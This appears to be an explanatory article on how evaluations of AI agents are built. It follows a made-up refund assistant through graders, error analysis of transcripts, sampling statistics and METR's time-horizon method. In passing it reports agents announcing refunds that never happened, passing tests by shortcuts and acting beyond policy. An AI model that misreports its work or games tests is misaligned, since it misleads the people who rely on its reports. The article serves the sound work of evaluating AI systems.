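# How evaluations of AI models are built: observing failures, generating tests with language models, and checking the results

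## What an evaluation consists of and when its result can be trusted

An evaluation of an AI model, or "eval" for short, consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a method of scoring what it does. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Early evaluations of these models resembled school exams, in which the model gave one answer to each question and was scored against an answer key. Many models now work as agents, which call software tools, read the results and choose the next step, repeating this until they finish the job. A test of an agent has to supply the tools, a small environment for them to act on and a way to check afterwards whether the right thing happened in it.

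AI developers run evaluations to find out whether a new model improves on the last one, companies run them on the products they build with those models, and government institutes run them to estimate risks. Consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide for comment in January 2026. Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of nine countries and the European Union, published a joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing and running existing evaluations but not building new ones. Advice on building them is scattered across engineering notes, research papers and practitioners' guides.

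### One test of a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. The shop and its numbers are made up for illustration. Its policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery. The assistant must verify the customer's identity and get an explicit yes before it issues a refund, and it must pass any refund above $100 to a human employee. It has five tools for verifying an identity, looking up an order, fetching the policy text, issuing a refund and handing the conversation to an employee.

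A *task* is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. In this one, a customer writes that the kettle she ordered arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Before the run, the test's builder fills a practice database with her order, a $40 kettle and an $18 set of mugs, both delivered twelve days ago. The success criterion is that the database ends up with exactly one new refund record, for the kettle, for $40, to the card she paid with, and no other changes. The assistant sees the customer's messages, the policy and the tools, but not the success criterion.

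In most tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer, working from a short private brief ("you want the kettle refunded to your card, and you are keeping the mugs"). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test, works this way. One of its simulated shoppers wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The brief is this specific because it must allow only one correct ending. If it left out the payment method, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, and the database would come out different even if the agent made no mistake.

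One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Model outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials. The *transcript*, or trace, is the full record of a trial, made up of every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the trial ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refund assistant can fail in the same way if it sends a warm message saying the money is on its way when no refund record exists.

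A *grader* is whatever scores the trial, or some aspect of it. For the kettle, one piece of code compares the final database with the correct one, and another checks that the assistant told the customer the amount. Yao and colleagues combine two such checks by multiplication:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent that refunds the kettle correctly but never mentions the $40 therefore scores 1 × 0 = 0, the same as one that does nothing.

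Whether that is fair depends on what the shop wants to learn. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails at the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Its example of a refund test also uses more graders. Code checks that the ticket is closed, the refund is processed, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount is no more than $100 and the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model acting as a grader (a judge model) assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The builder can require every grader to pass, or weight the scores and set a threshold for the total.

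People often confuse two layers of software used in an evaluation. The *scaffold* turns a model into an agent by passing it the customer's message, carrying out the tool calls it asks for and feeding back the results. The *evaluation harness*, which the shop's customers never use, runs the test. It sets up a fresh database, starts the trials, stores the transcripts, applies the graders and adds up the scores. A score always belongs to a model and a scaffold together, so a shop that rewrites its scaffold has a new system to test even if the model stays the same.

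A *suite* is a collection of tasks meant to measure one capability or behaviour. A refunds suite might include the kettle task, one with a late request, one with a $250 coffee machine and one with a customer who gives the wrong name.

These words are not standard across the field. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free and popular framework for running evaluations, a "task" is the whole evaluation and a "sample" is a single case. Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the glossary of a tool for running agents in isolated environments, uses "task" and "trial" in the senses above but calls a suite a "dataset". NAAIMES uses "test item" for a single case and warns that many people call one evaluation a "benchmark" and the whole activity of testing "evaluation".

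### Three purposes

The most public use of evaluations is to compare general-purpose models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores help buyers shortlist models.

Benchmarks like GPQA Diamond tell the shop little about its refund assistant. *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide that grew out of courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The agent has to pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. GPQA Diamond can't test either of these because it has no access to the shop's systems. A product evaluation therefore tests everything the customer depends on: the model, prompts, tools and application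 code. Even a retail benchmark doesn't replace it. Researchers still use the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, as *Counsel* (2026) did to collect examples of agent behaviour, but those tasks follow the rules of an invented retailer and don't test another shop's 30-day limit.

A third kind of evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a certain way. NAAIMES calls these propensity evaluations. A common target is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that a shop allows refunds for 90 days. The shop's AI assistant has the policy text and can read it, so there is little doubt about its ability. The evaluator wants to know how often it gives in when the customer pushes. The natural result is a rate over many different conversations, each of which must give the model an opportunity to show the behaviour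 without telling it to.

In any comparison, NAAIMES advises, the scoring has to stay the same for every model, but whether to hold the prompts constant also depends on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt that brings out its best performance. That prompt may differ between models, and one that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. The shop should instead test with the prompt its customers will get, even if that prompt has weaknesses.

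### Capability suites and regression suites

Product teams use two kinds of suite. A *capability suite* measures what the system can do well. Anthropic advises starting it with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and has room to improve. A *regression suite* checks whether the system still handles everything it used to handle. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, because any drop means that something has broken. Tasks can move from the first suite to the second. For example, once the assistant reliably refunds damaged goods, the kettle task no longer measures progress, but it can still show whether a later change has broken that ability.

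*AI Evals* cautions against chasing high pass rates and suggests that a suite with a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful than one at 100%. This advice makes sense for a capability suite, because once a system passes nearly every solvable task, the suite can no longer show further improvement. It does not apply to a regression suite, where a 70% pass rate would be a serious problem requiring immediate attention.

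It is also a reason to report regression and capability results separately. Suppose the current version passes all 40 of the shop's regression tasks and 6 of its 20 capability tasks. The pooled score is 46 out of 60, or 77%. A new version passes four more capability tasks but fails four regression tasks. The pooled score is still 46 out of 60, even though customers with cracked kettles are now complaining about the new failures.

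### Reliability and validity

Whether a score can be trusted depends on two properties, whose names AI researchers have borrowed from educational and psychological testing. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Validity* is how far a score supports the claim made from it. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity in terms of a specific interpretation of the scores for a given use. On that definition, a test is valid only for particular claims and may be worthless for others.

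An evaluation can give a reliable result that doesn't support the conclusion someone draws from it. In all 40 of the shop's regression tasks, the customer is entitled to the refund. Someone changes the assistant so that it pays whoever asks, without checking the delivery date. The team runs the suite on three consecutive days, and the assistant passes all 40 tasks each time. The result is reliable, but the manager would be wrong to conclude that the assistant applies the refund policy, because the suite includes no customer whom the policy would turn away. The result is good evidence for the narrower claim that the assistant can complete a refund when one is due.

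Running the suite more often would not have exposed the problem, and a little notation shows why. Classical test theory, in NCME's account, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The true score, T, is the average score over an unlimited number of strictly equivalent versions of the test. Despite its name, it can be systematically wrong, because T includes the effect of any gap that every version shares, such as having no customers whose requests should be refused. Averaging over more trials reduces the random error, E, but doesn't change T. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, similarly treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

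Gaps like the shop's also appear in careful published work. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the final database correct. They accept this limitation because the check is fast and objective. I think of it less as a defect in the test than as a limit on what the score can show. The score is evidence that the agent reached the right end state, but only partial evidence that it followed the rules.

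Systematic error can also come from things the test isn't meant to measure. A grader that accepts "$40.00" but rejects "40 dollars" is partly measuring formatting. If the tasks were in the model's training data (contamination), its score partly reflects memorization. Both effects recur on every run, so the scores look reliable.

The word "reliability" is also used for the consistency of the assistant, as distinct from the consistency of the test. Yao and colleagues use it this way, to mean whether an agent succeeds every time it faces the same request. A test can reliably measure an assistant that is unreliable in this sense. If an assistant passes the kettle task in 70% of trials (again illustrative), two single trials will disagree 42% of the time, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but with enough trials an evaluator can estimate the 70% pass rate quite precisely.

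Evaluators can check reliability mostly by running the test again, but they need an argument to show that it is valid. NAAIMES ask them to first write down the construct (the concept or capability they want to measure), its scope and what it excludes, and then to justify their choice of tasks against that definition. If the shop had defined its construct as "applies the refund policy, including refusals", the missing refusals would have been hard to overlook. NAAIMES also ask about external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

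When many scores exist, statistics can help check what benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that, across many models, scores on two tests of the same concept rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different concepts are less closely correlated. However, a weak correlation may reflect the nature of the concept rather than a poor test, and the method can't be applied until a benchmark's developers have documented what they meant to measure.

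### Where the test material comes from

Builders take evaluation tasks from human experts and their existing work, from language models, and from records of real use. Experts and their work can provide tasks that matter in practice, with answers that a competent person can vouch for. Language models can generate many varied tasks at little cost, including situations that nobody has met yet. Records of real use can provide the requests that users actually make, in their own words, and the failures that actually occur.

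Most evaluations combine handwritten and model-generated parts. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues designed the databases, tools and policies by hand, then had GPT-4 write the code that filled the databases with customers and orders. They wrote the instructions for the simulated customers themselves, revising each set after watching an agent attempt the task.

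## Finding failures in real use

With *error analysis*, the shop would build its refund tests from failures that have already happened rather than ones it imagines. Someone reads transcripts of real conversations, notes the failures, groups them into types and counts them. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who wrote *AI Evals*, call this the most important activity in evaluation and do it before writing any grader.

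Some software encourages people to choose what to test before reading the conversations. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying Anthropic's evaluation plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin proposed several possible failures and asked him to pick one to turn into a test. He had not yet read the conversations, so he could hardly tell whether the failure was real or worth the effort.

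### Reading, noting and counting

The first step is to sample transcripts. Each should cover the customer's whole case, including what happened after the assistant transferred her to an employee. Husain writes that many failures occur at this handover because the assistant transfers the customer too early, too late or without the context the employee needs. Reviewers will miss these failures if the shop's log stops at the handover.

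Next, a person who knows the product reads each transcript and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong. Social scientists do the same with interviews and call it open coding. The reader focuses on the first failure because it often causes the later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, it may then quote the wrong price and refuse a refund that was due. Separate notes on each of these would make one lookup mistake look like several problems. With practice, the reader can also note unrelated failures in the same transcript.

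The reader notes the problem and looks for its cause later. *AI Evals* recommends this partly because a reader who stops to diagnose every failure gets through far fewer transcripts. The notes should also include problems that the model could not have avoided. For example, if the assistant tells a customer that her order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader should note the missing link even if the assistant has no tool for fetching one.

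Third, the reader groups the notes into failure types. "Said the 30 days were up, but the kettle came last week" and "refused, counted from the day she ordered" belong to the same type, because in both cases the assistant counts the deadline from the wrong date. A label such as "policy problems" would be too broad, because it would also cover skipping the identity check, which needs a different fix. The reader then counts the transcripts in each type and ranks the types by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

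For an agent that works in stages, a second tally, called a transition failure matrix, helps locate failures. Each row is the last stage that succeeded, and each column is the stage where the first failure occurred. Husain shows one for an agent that answers questions by querying a database. Twelve failures occurred between writing the query and running it, compared with two at another transition, so the query was the first thing to investigate.

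The reading stops when new transcripts no longer add a failure type or change an existing one. *AI Evals* recommends reading at least 30 transcripts without any help from a model, building up a pool of about 100, and going on past that while there is still something to learn. Statistics offers a rough check on this judgement, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If the transcripts are a random sample and each has at most one noted failure, then

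P(next transcript shows a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of transcripts read and N₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. A team that has read 100 transcripts and has four types with a single example each should expect about one transcript in 25 to bring something new.

Husain and Shankar say teams typically repeat the review every two to four weeks, reading at least 100 new transcripts each time, and suggest looking at 10 to 20 unusual ones every week in between. A new prompt, a new model or a burst of complaints is a reason to start the next review early.

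### Why the reading comes before any grader

Much of the reason to look for failures before building graders is that it saves work. A language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to list in advance, and a grader for an imagined failure takes as much work as a grader for a real one. Many of the failures found by reading conversations need no grader. If the assistant's instructions never mention summarising the case for the employee who takes over, the shop can add a sentence asking for a summary. It can then keep labour-intensive graders for failures that persist after the obvious fixes.

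Another, less obvious reason is that people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read, which *AI Evals* calls criteria drift. A reviewer who starts with a checklist tends to look for what is on it. For example, a support assistant might pass refunds to a human exactly as the policy requires, and so satisfy every item on a checklist drawn from the policy, but only someone reading the conversations would notice that customers find the process frustrating.

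This advice rests mostly on experience. Husain and Shankar present it as opinion that holds in most cases, and they earn money teaching it. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer describes one supporting case, in which the team behind the apartment-leasing assistant NurtureBoss adopted a workflow that began with a systematic review of the assistant's conversations. The review turned up problems with conversation flow, handovers to humans and rescheduling. A ready-made "helpfulness" score would not have shown the team that rescheduling needed work.

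One experiment suggests the same conclusion. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* compares ways of annotating about 50 failed agent transcripts from τ-bench, with some 700 steps between them. Experts and judge models either wrote open-ended critiques of the faulty steps or also assigned each one an error type from a fixed list. The experts agreed more with each other and with the models when the annotations were only open-ended critiques. Atla is a vendor testing its own methods on a modest sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that fixed categories make problems harder to notice. The experiment also suggests marking the step where the first failure happened as well as describing the failure.

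Researchers who build benchmarks have reached a similar position. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result alone can mislead. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut, fail because of a limitation in its scaffold, or do something dangerous on the way to a correct result. They want evaluators to analyse the full logs of test runs systematically, which amounts to error analysis on the evaluation itself.

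*AI Evals* allows an exception to this order when the builder knows exactly what success looks like, as with an instruction never to mention competitors. The builder can then write the check early. The shop's $100 limit is such a rule. If the builder waited for real customers to reveal that the assistant will refund $5,000 without approval, the shop could lose that money before anyone wrote a test. Even here, Husain advises attacking one's own product until the failure occurs at least once, which shows that it is possible and gives the builder an example to work from.

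### Which transcripts to read

How a team samples transcripts determines which failures it can find. The methods below are ordered roughly from most exploratory to most targeted, except for active learning, which combines exploratory and targeted sampling.

| Method | In the refund example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 100 of last month's conversations | A small batch can miss rare failures |
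| Clusters | A few conversations each about damage, late parcels and wrong items | The result depends on how the software measures similarity |
| Unusual signals | Very long conversations, or two calls to the refund tool | An unusual conversation may be perfectly good |
| Automatic flags | Conversations that a judge model marks as likely failures | The model favours failures it already recognises |
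| Complaints | Conversations with a low rating or an angry email afterwards | Customers do not report everything |
| Active learning | Conversations chosen in light of the notes so far | The choice depends on what the reader has already noticed |

In machine learning, active learning means asking a person to label the examples most useful for the system's next update. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Shankar's tool for applying this idea to transcripts. A person annotates transcripts in a small review application while an AI agent keeps the list of failure types up to date. Whenever a new type appears, the agent checks earlier transcripts for it, then picks the next transcripts to show, looking for both more failures of that type and something different.

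This finds failures quickly, but it distorts the counts. If the agent looks for more conversations like the last bad one, bad conversations will be far more common in the pool than in the shop's traffic. A pool chosen for diversity has the same problem, though less severely, because rare kinds of request are more common in it than in real use. The team can use either pool to list what can go wrong, but to learn how often each failure happens, it also needs a separate random batch. *AI Evals* recommends including some random transcripts every time because they may also show failures that none of the current signals pick up.

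### What 150 refund transcripts can show

Suppose the shop handled 10,000 refund conversations last month and 200 of them led to complaints. The support manager reads a random sample of 100 from all 10,000 and another random sample of 50 from the 200 that led to complaints. She notes the first failure in each conversation. The numbers are illustrative.

| First thing that went wrong | 100 random | 50 with complaints |
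|---|---|---|
| Passed the customer to an employee without a summary | 6 | 8 |
| Counted the 30 days from the order date | 3 | 21 |
| Refunded the whole order instead of one item | 2 | 0 |
| Announced a refund that does not exist | 1 | 14 |
| Nothing | 88 | 7 |

In the random sample, 12 of 100 conversations went wrong, so her best estimate for the whole month is 12%. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%. In the complaint sample, 43 of 50 went wrong, or 86%, but that figure applies only to customers who complained. Pooling the two samples gives 55 of 150, or 37%, which doesn't estimate the failure rate for either the whole month or the complaints. Reading 80 complaints instead of 50 would have raised the pooled figure to about 45% without any change in the assistant.

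Complaints also change the order of the failures. Missing summaries lead the random sample, while the deadline mistake leads the complaints. Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

P(type | complaint) = P(complaint | type) × P(type) / P(complaint)

A failure type's share of the complaints depends on how common it is, P(type), and how likely it is to make people complain, P(complaint | type). Nonexistent refunds make up 1% of the random sample but 28% of the complaints. Since 2% of all conversations led to a complaint, P(complaint | type) is 0.28 × 0.02 / 0.01, or 56%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single transcript from the random sample, but it is plausible, since people waiting for money notice when it doesn't arrive. The same calculation gives about 5% for missing summaries. No customer complained about a refund that covered extra items, such as her mugs as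 well as her kettle.

The complaints were still useful to the manager. They included 14 examples of the nonexistent refund, compared with one in the random sample, and 14 is enough to see what the cases have in common. They also show that the monthly total is at least about 56 conversations, which is 28% of the 200 complaints. Once she can describe the failure precisely, she may be able to stop sampling, because a short query can search all 10,000 conversations for ones in which the assistant announced a refund and the database has no record of it.

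Accounting for harm can reverse the ranking again. Suppose a missing summary costs the shop $2 of an employee's time, and a nonexistent refund costs $30 in follow-up work and disputed payments. At the rates in the random sample, 600 missing summaries cost $1,200 a month and 100 nonexistent refunds cost $3,000, so the rarest failure in the sample deserves attention before the most common one.

The manager is also worried about refunds above $100 that no employee approved. She finds none among the 100 random conversations, but this does not mean there are none in the other 9,900. If a fraction p of conversations has this failure, the chance that 100 random ones all lack it is (1 − p)^100. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

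(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The sample could therefore contain no cases even if the true rate were about 3%, and 3% of 10,000 is 300 unapproved refunds a month. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n after n conversations with no cases. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the manager would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a case, so querying the refund records would be quicker.

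Someone who reads conversations until they stop learning anything new has probably seen the common failures, but may have missed rare, serious ones. A failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

### Summarising conversations at scale

The shop's staff won't read 10,000 conversations, and a large AI developer has far more, many of them private. *Clio* (2024) gave an early detailed account of one solution, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The system uses language models to remove personal details and sets a strict minimum for how many conversations a group must contain before it can be published.

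*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, describes how the system works. A model reads each conversation and describes one aspect of it, such as what the user was asking for, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies a person. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and each cluster gets a summary. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example). Another model then grades each remaining summary for privacy, from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names or locations) to 5 (contains only general details). The original system also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

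The choice of aspect is important for error analysis. A cluster of 900 requests to refund damaged goods shows the shop that its suite needs such tasks, but not whether those customers got their money. The shop could instead have the model write down something like what the customer still needed at the end. It would then rely on the model to recognise failures, and if the model treated the assistant's announcement of a refund as proof, it would miss refunds that were never made.

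The threshold that protects privacy also removes rare failures. If 1% of conversations involve nonexistent refunds, the shop would have 100 of them among its 10,000 conversations, and they could form a cluster above a threshold of 50. A shop with 2,000 conversations would have about 20, and the system would discard the cluster. The filtering also doesn't guarantee privacy. Models both strip out private details and do the final check, and *AI Evals* warns that redaction tools can miss sensitive information, so someone has to check their output. A small team may do better with a few transcripts from customers who have agreed to share them, or with help from experts who are allowed to see the originals.

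More recent tools bring clustering to individual products. Husain suggests applying Clio's approach to coding sessions to find which kinds of work a coding benchmark should cover. Shankar's review tool also starts with clusters, but the agent uses them to choose which transcripts a person will read. Clio, by contrast, was designed so that analysts could learn from conversations without opening them. A builder needs the transcripts to write test tasks, because cluster summaries are too general and leave out the customer's words, the tool calls and the point at which things went wrong.

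### How closely automated analysis matches people

hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) advised against letting a model do the whole error analysis, even though that would save most of the reading, mainly because models group failures too loosely. If user feedback keeps mentioning "lag", a model might file it under general performance issues, and the team would miss a recurring complaint about slow responses. It might also group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long" as login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem. The guide recommends that a person read and annotate the first 30 to 50 transcripts. A model can then propose groupings for the person to correct, and suggest which of the agreed types apply to each new transcript.

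*Do Automated Evals Work?*, a July 2026 study by Parlance Labs, compared the results of automated evaluation systems with labels that people gave to 100 transcripts, according to *AI Evals*. The people seem to have done better. In a review of Anthropic's plugin two months later, Husain linked to the study when he praised the plugin for discovering issues that "other auto-eval approaches haven’t been able to find". The issues it found included problems with handovers to humans and with formatting. He rated its performance the strongest he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in a single pass, but still recommended holding off on using it.

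That verdict comes from someone with a stake in human-led review, and it rests on one informal session with one product's conversations. It still suggests that the gap is narrowing and that advice from 2025 about what models miss may already be too pessimistic. The case for reading the first transcripts oneself depends less on the models' skill, because the reader is also working out what the product should do.

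The result of a comparison like this depends on whether it counts individual failures or types of failure. Suppose a tool reads the manager's 100 random transcripts and finds every failure except the two refunds for a whole order. It has found 10 of the 12 failures, or 83%, but only three of the four types, and the type it missed is the one that customers never report. The count of types matters more for building a suite, because one example is enough to start writing a task, but a type that nobody has seen gets no task. People's labels are also imperfect, so if the tool reports a real problem that the readers overlooked, a simple comparison will count it as a false alarm.

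### What usage records leave out

Some failures don't appear in the shop's transcripts, however well it samples and reads them. If a conversation stops after the assistant asks for an order number a second time, the customer may have found the answer in her email, telephoned the shop, or given up on the $40, and the transcript would be the same in each case. The shop can sometimes tell which happened by checking whether she called later or disputed the charge with her bank.

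Other failures go unnoticed because the interaction seems to have succeeded. Salesforce, a business-software company, analysed transcripts of interactions that appeared successful in the logs and found that nearly one in seven had failed the user. The share elsewhere will depend on what a system logs as success and what its analysts count as failure. A team that reads only the sessions its software has flagged will miss these failures.

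Real conversations also don't come with a known correct outcome. In the kettle task, the builder knew the correct ending because he or she had filled the database. In a real conversation, the manager has to work out what the assistant should have done from the delivery date, that day's policy and whatever she can learn about the damage, and sometimes she can't. Husain notes that teams checking live traffic usually lack reference outputs and so depend more on judge models, which cost more than comparing a result with a known one. Someone has to decide what the right outcome was before the shop can turn a real conversation into a test task or replay it against a new version.

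Finally, the records contain only what people chose to try. If the assistant has handled product exchanges badly for months, customers who want one will have learned to telephone instead. Exchange requests then disappear from the transcripts and the overall failure rate falls, although the assistant is no better at handling them. Long tasks probably disappear in the same way, because people who have watched an assistant lose track halfway through a complicated request will give it shorter ones. The builder therefore has to measure separately how success changes with task length.

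## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

An employee at the shop can settle a request like the one about the kettle in a few minutes. Suppose the shop also wants its assistant to check a month of refunds against the card company's records, which takes an employee about six hours (an illustrative figure). A long job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils everything after it, so a high pass rate on short requests is weak evidence that the assistant can do this job. The manager can't check the transcripts to find out, because nobody has given the assistant the job yet.

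METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a widely cited method for measuring how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

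### Timing people and agents on the same tasks

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all of them software work and all scored by code. Sixty-six are single steps that take a skilled person 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) or writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are research-engineering projects in machine learning that take eight hours each.

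METR then timed people doing the tasks. It hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.3. The geometric mean gives "twice as long" and "half as long" equal weight, which suits a method that compares times as multiples of each other. For 21 tasks, no successful attempt had been timed, so the researchers estimated the length themselves.

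Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now gives the number as six. Before those runs, METR tries the agent on a separate, smaller set of tasks, chooses a scaffold for it and fixes trivial causes of failure. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. When the raw score is a number, such as how much faster a program runs, METR bases the pass mark on what people achieved.

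### Fitting the curve

With a length and a set of passes and fails for every task, the evaluator fits a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of human length t. The fitting software finds h, the 50% time horizon, and b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and P is one half.

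Take an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7, both illustrative. To find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, set P to 0.8 and solve:

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386

log₂(h / t) = 1.386 / 0.7 = 1.98

t = 4 / 2^1.98 ≈ 1 hour

The same curve gives a prediction for any other length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
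| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, b. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b from about 0.7 to 0.54. At a ratio of four, an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

A shop that issues refunds needs a success rate nearer 99%, and on this curve the model reaches 99% at a task length of two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could change the result. At that level, the manager learns more from testing the model on the exact job she wants to delegate than from a fitted curve.

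The curve also doesn't show why agents fail at longer tasks, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent built on OpenAI's later o1 model. In 12 of its runs, the GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two for the o1 agent. The o1 agent gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for the GPT-4 agent. The counts aren't a clean comparison because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but a developer would fix repetition and giving up too early in different ways.

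### What a four-hour horizon means

An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks may reliably do some of them and always fail at others. In METR's example, an agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can do a particular job, such as the shop's monthly check.

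A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, a week's worth of refund requests isn't a 40-hour task. The monthly check would count as long only if its parts depended on each other, for instance if a mismatch found in one week changed how to read the next.

A task's measured length depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs both to the people who maintained the code and to outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the shop's six-hour figure comes from someone who has done the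 monthly check for years, the job might take a newcomer 30 hours, and an agent with a published horizon of six hours would probably fail it.

The human times are also somewhat uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that averaging only the successful attempts ignores people who ran out of time or gave up. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Accounting for the failures increases the estimated task lengths and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, or how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues likewise had more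 confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, which may not hold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A team making its own length curve should plot the success rate at each length beside the fitted line, so that a flat stretch like this is visible.

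Finally, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. The shop's monthly check would be fairly messy if the card company's records use different order numbers, or if someone has to ask a colleague about a missing entry.

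### Estimating task length from real use

Timing people is expensive, but a developer with millions of real conversations can have a model estimate the times from those instead. Anthropic (2026) did this in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It drew a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude read each one and answered set questions, including whether Claude had completed the task and how long a competent person would have needed without AI.

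The researchers sorted the conversations by type of work, using O*NET, a database that breaks occupations down into tasks. For each type, they plotted the success rate against the average time a person would need, then drew a straight line through the points. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for work that takes under an hour to roughly 45% for work that takes five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell far more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

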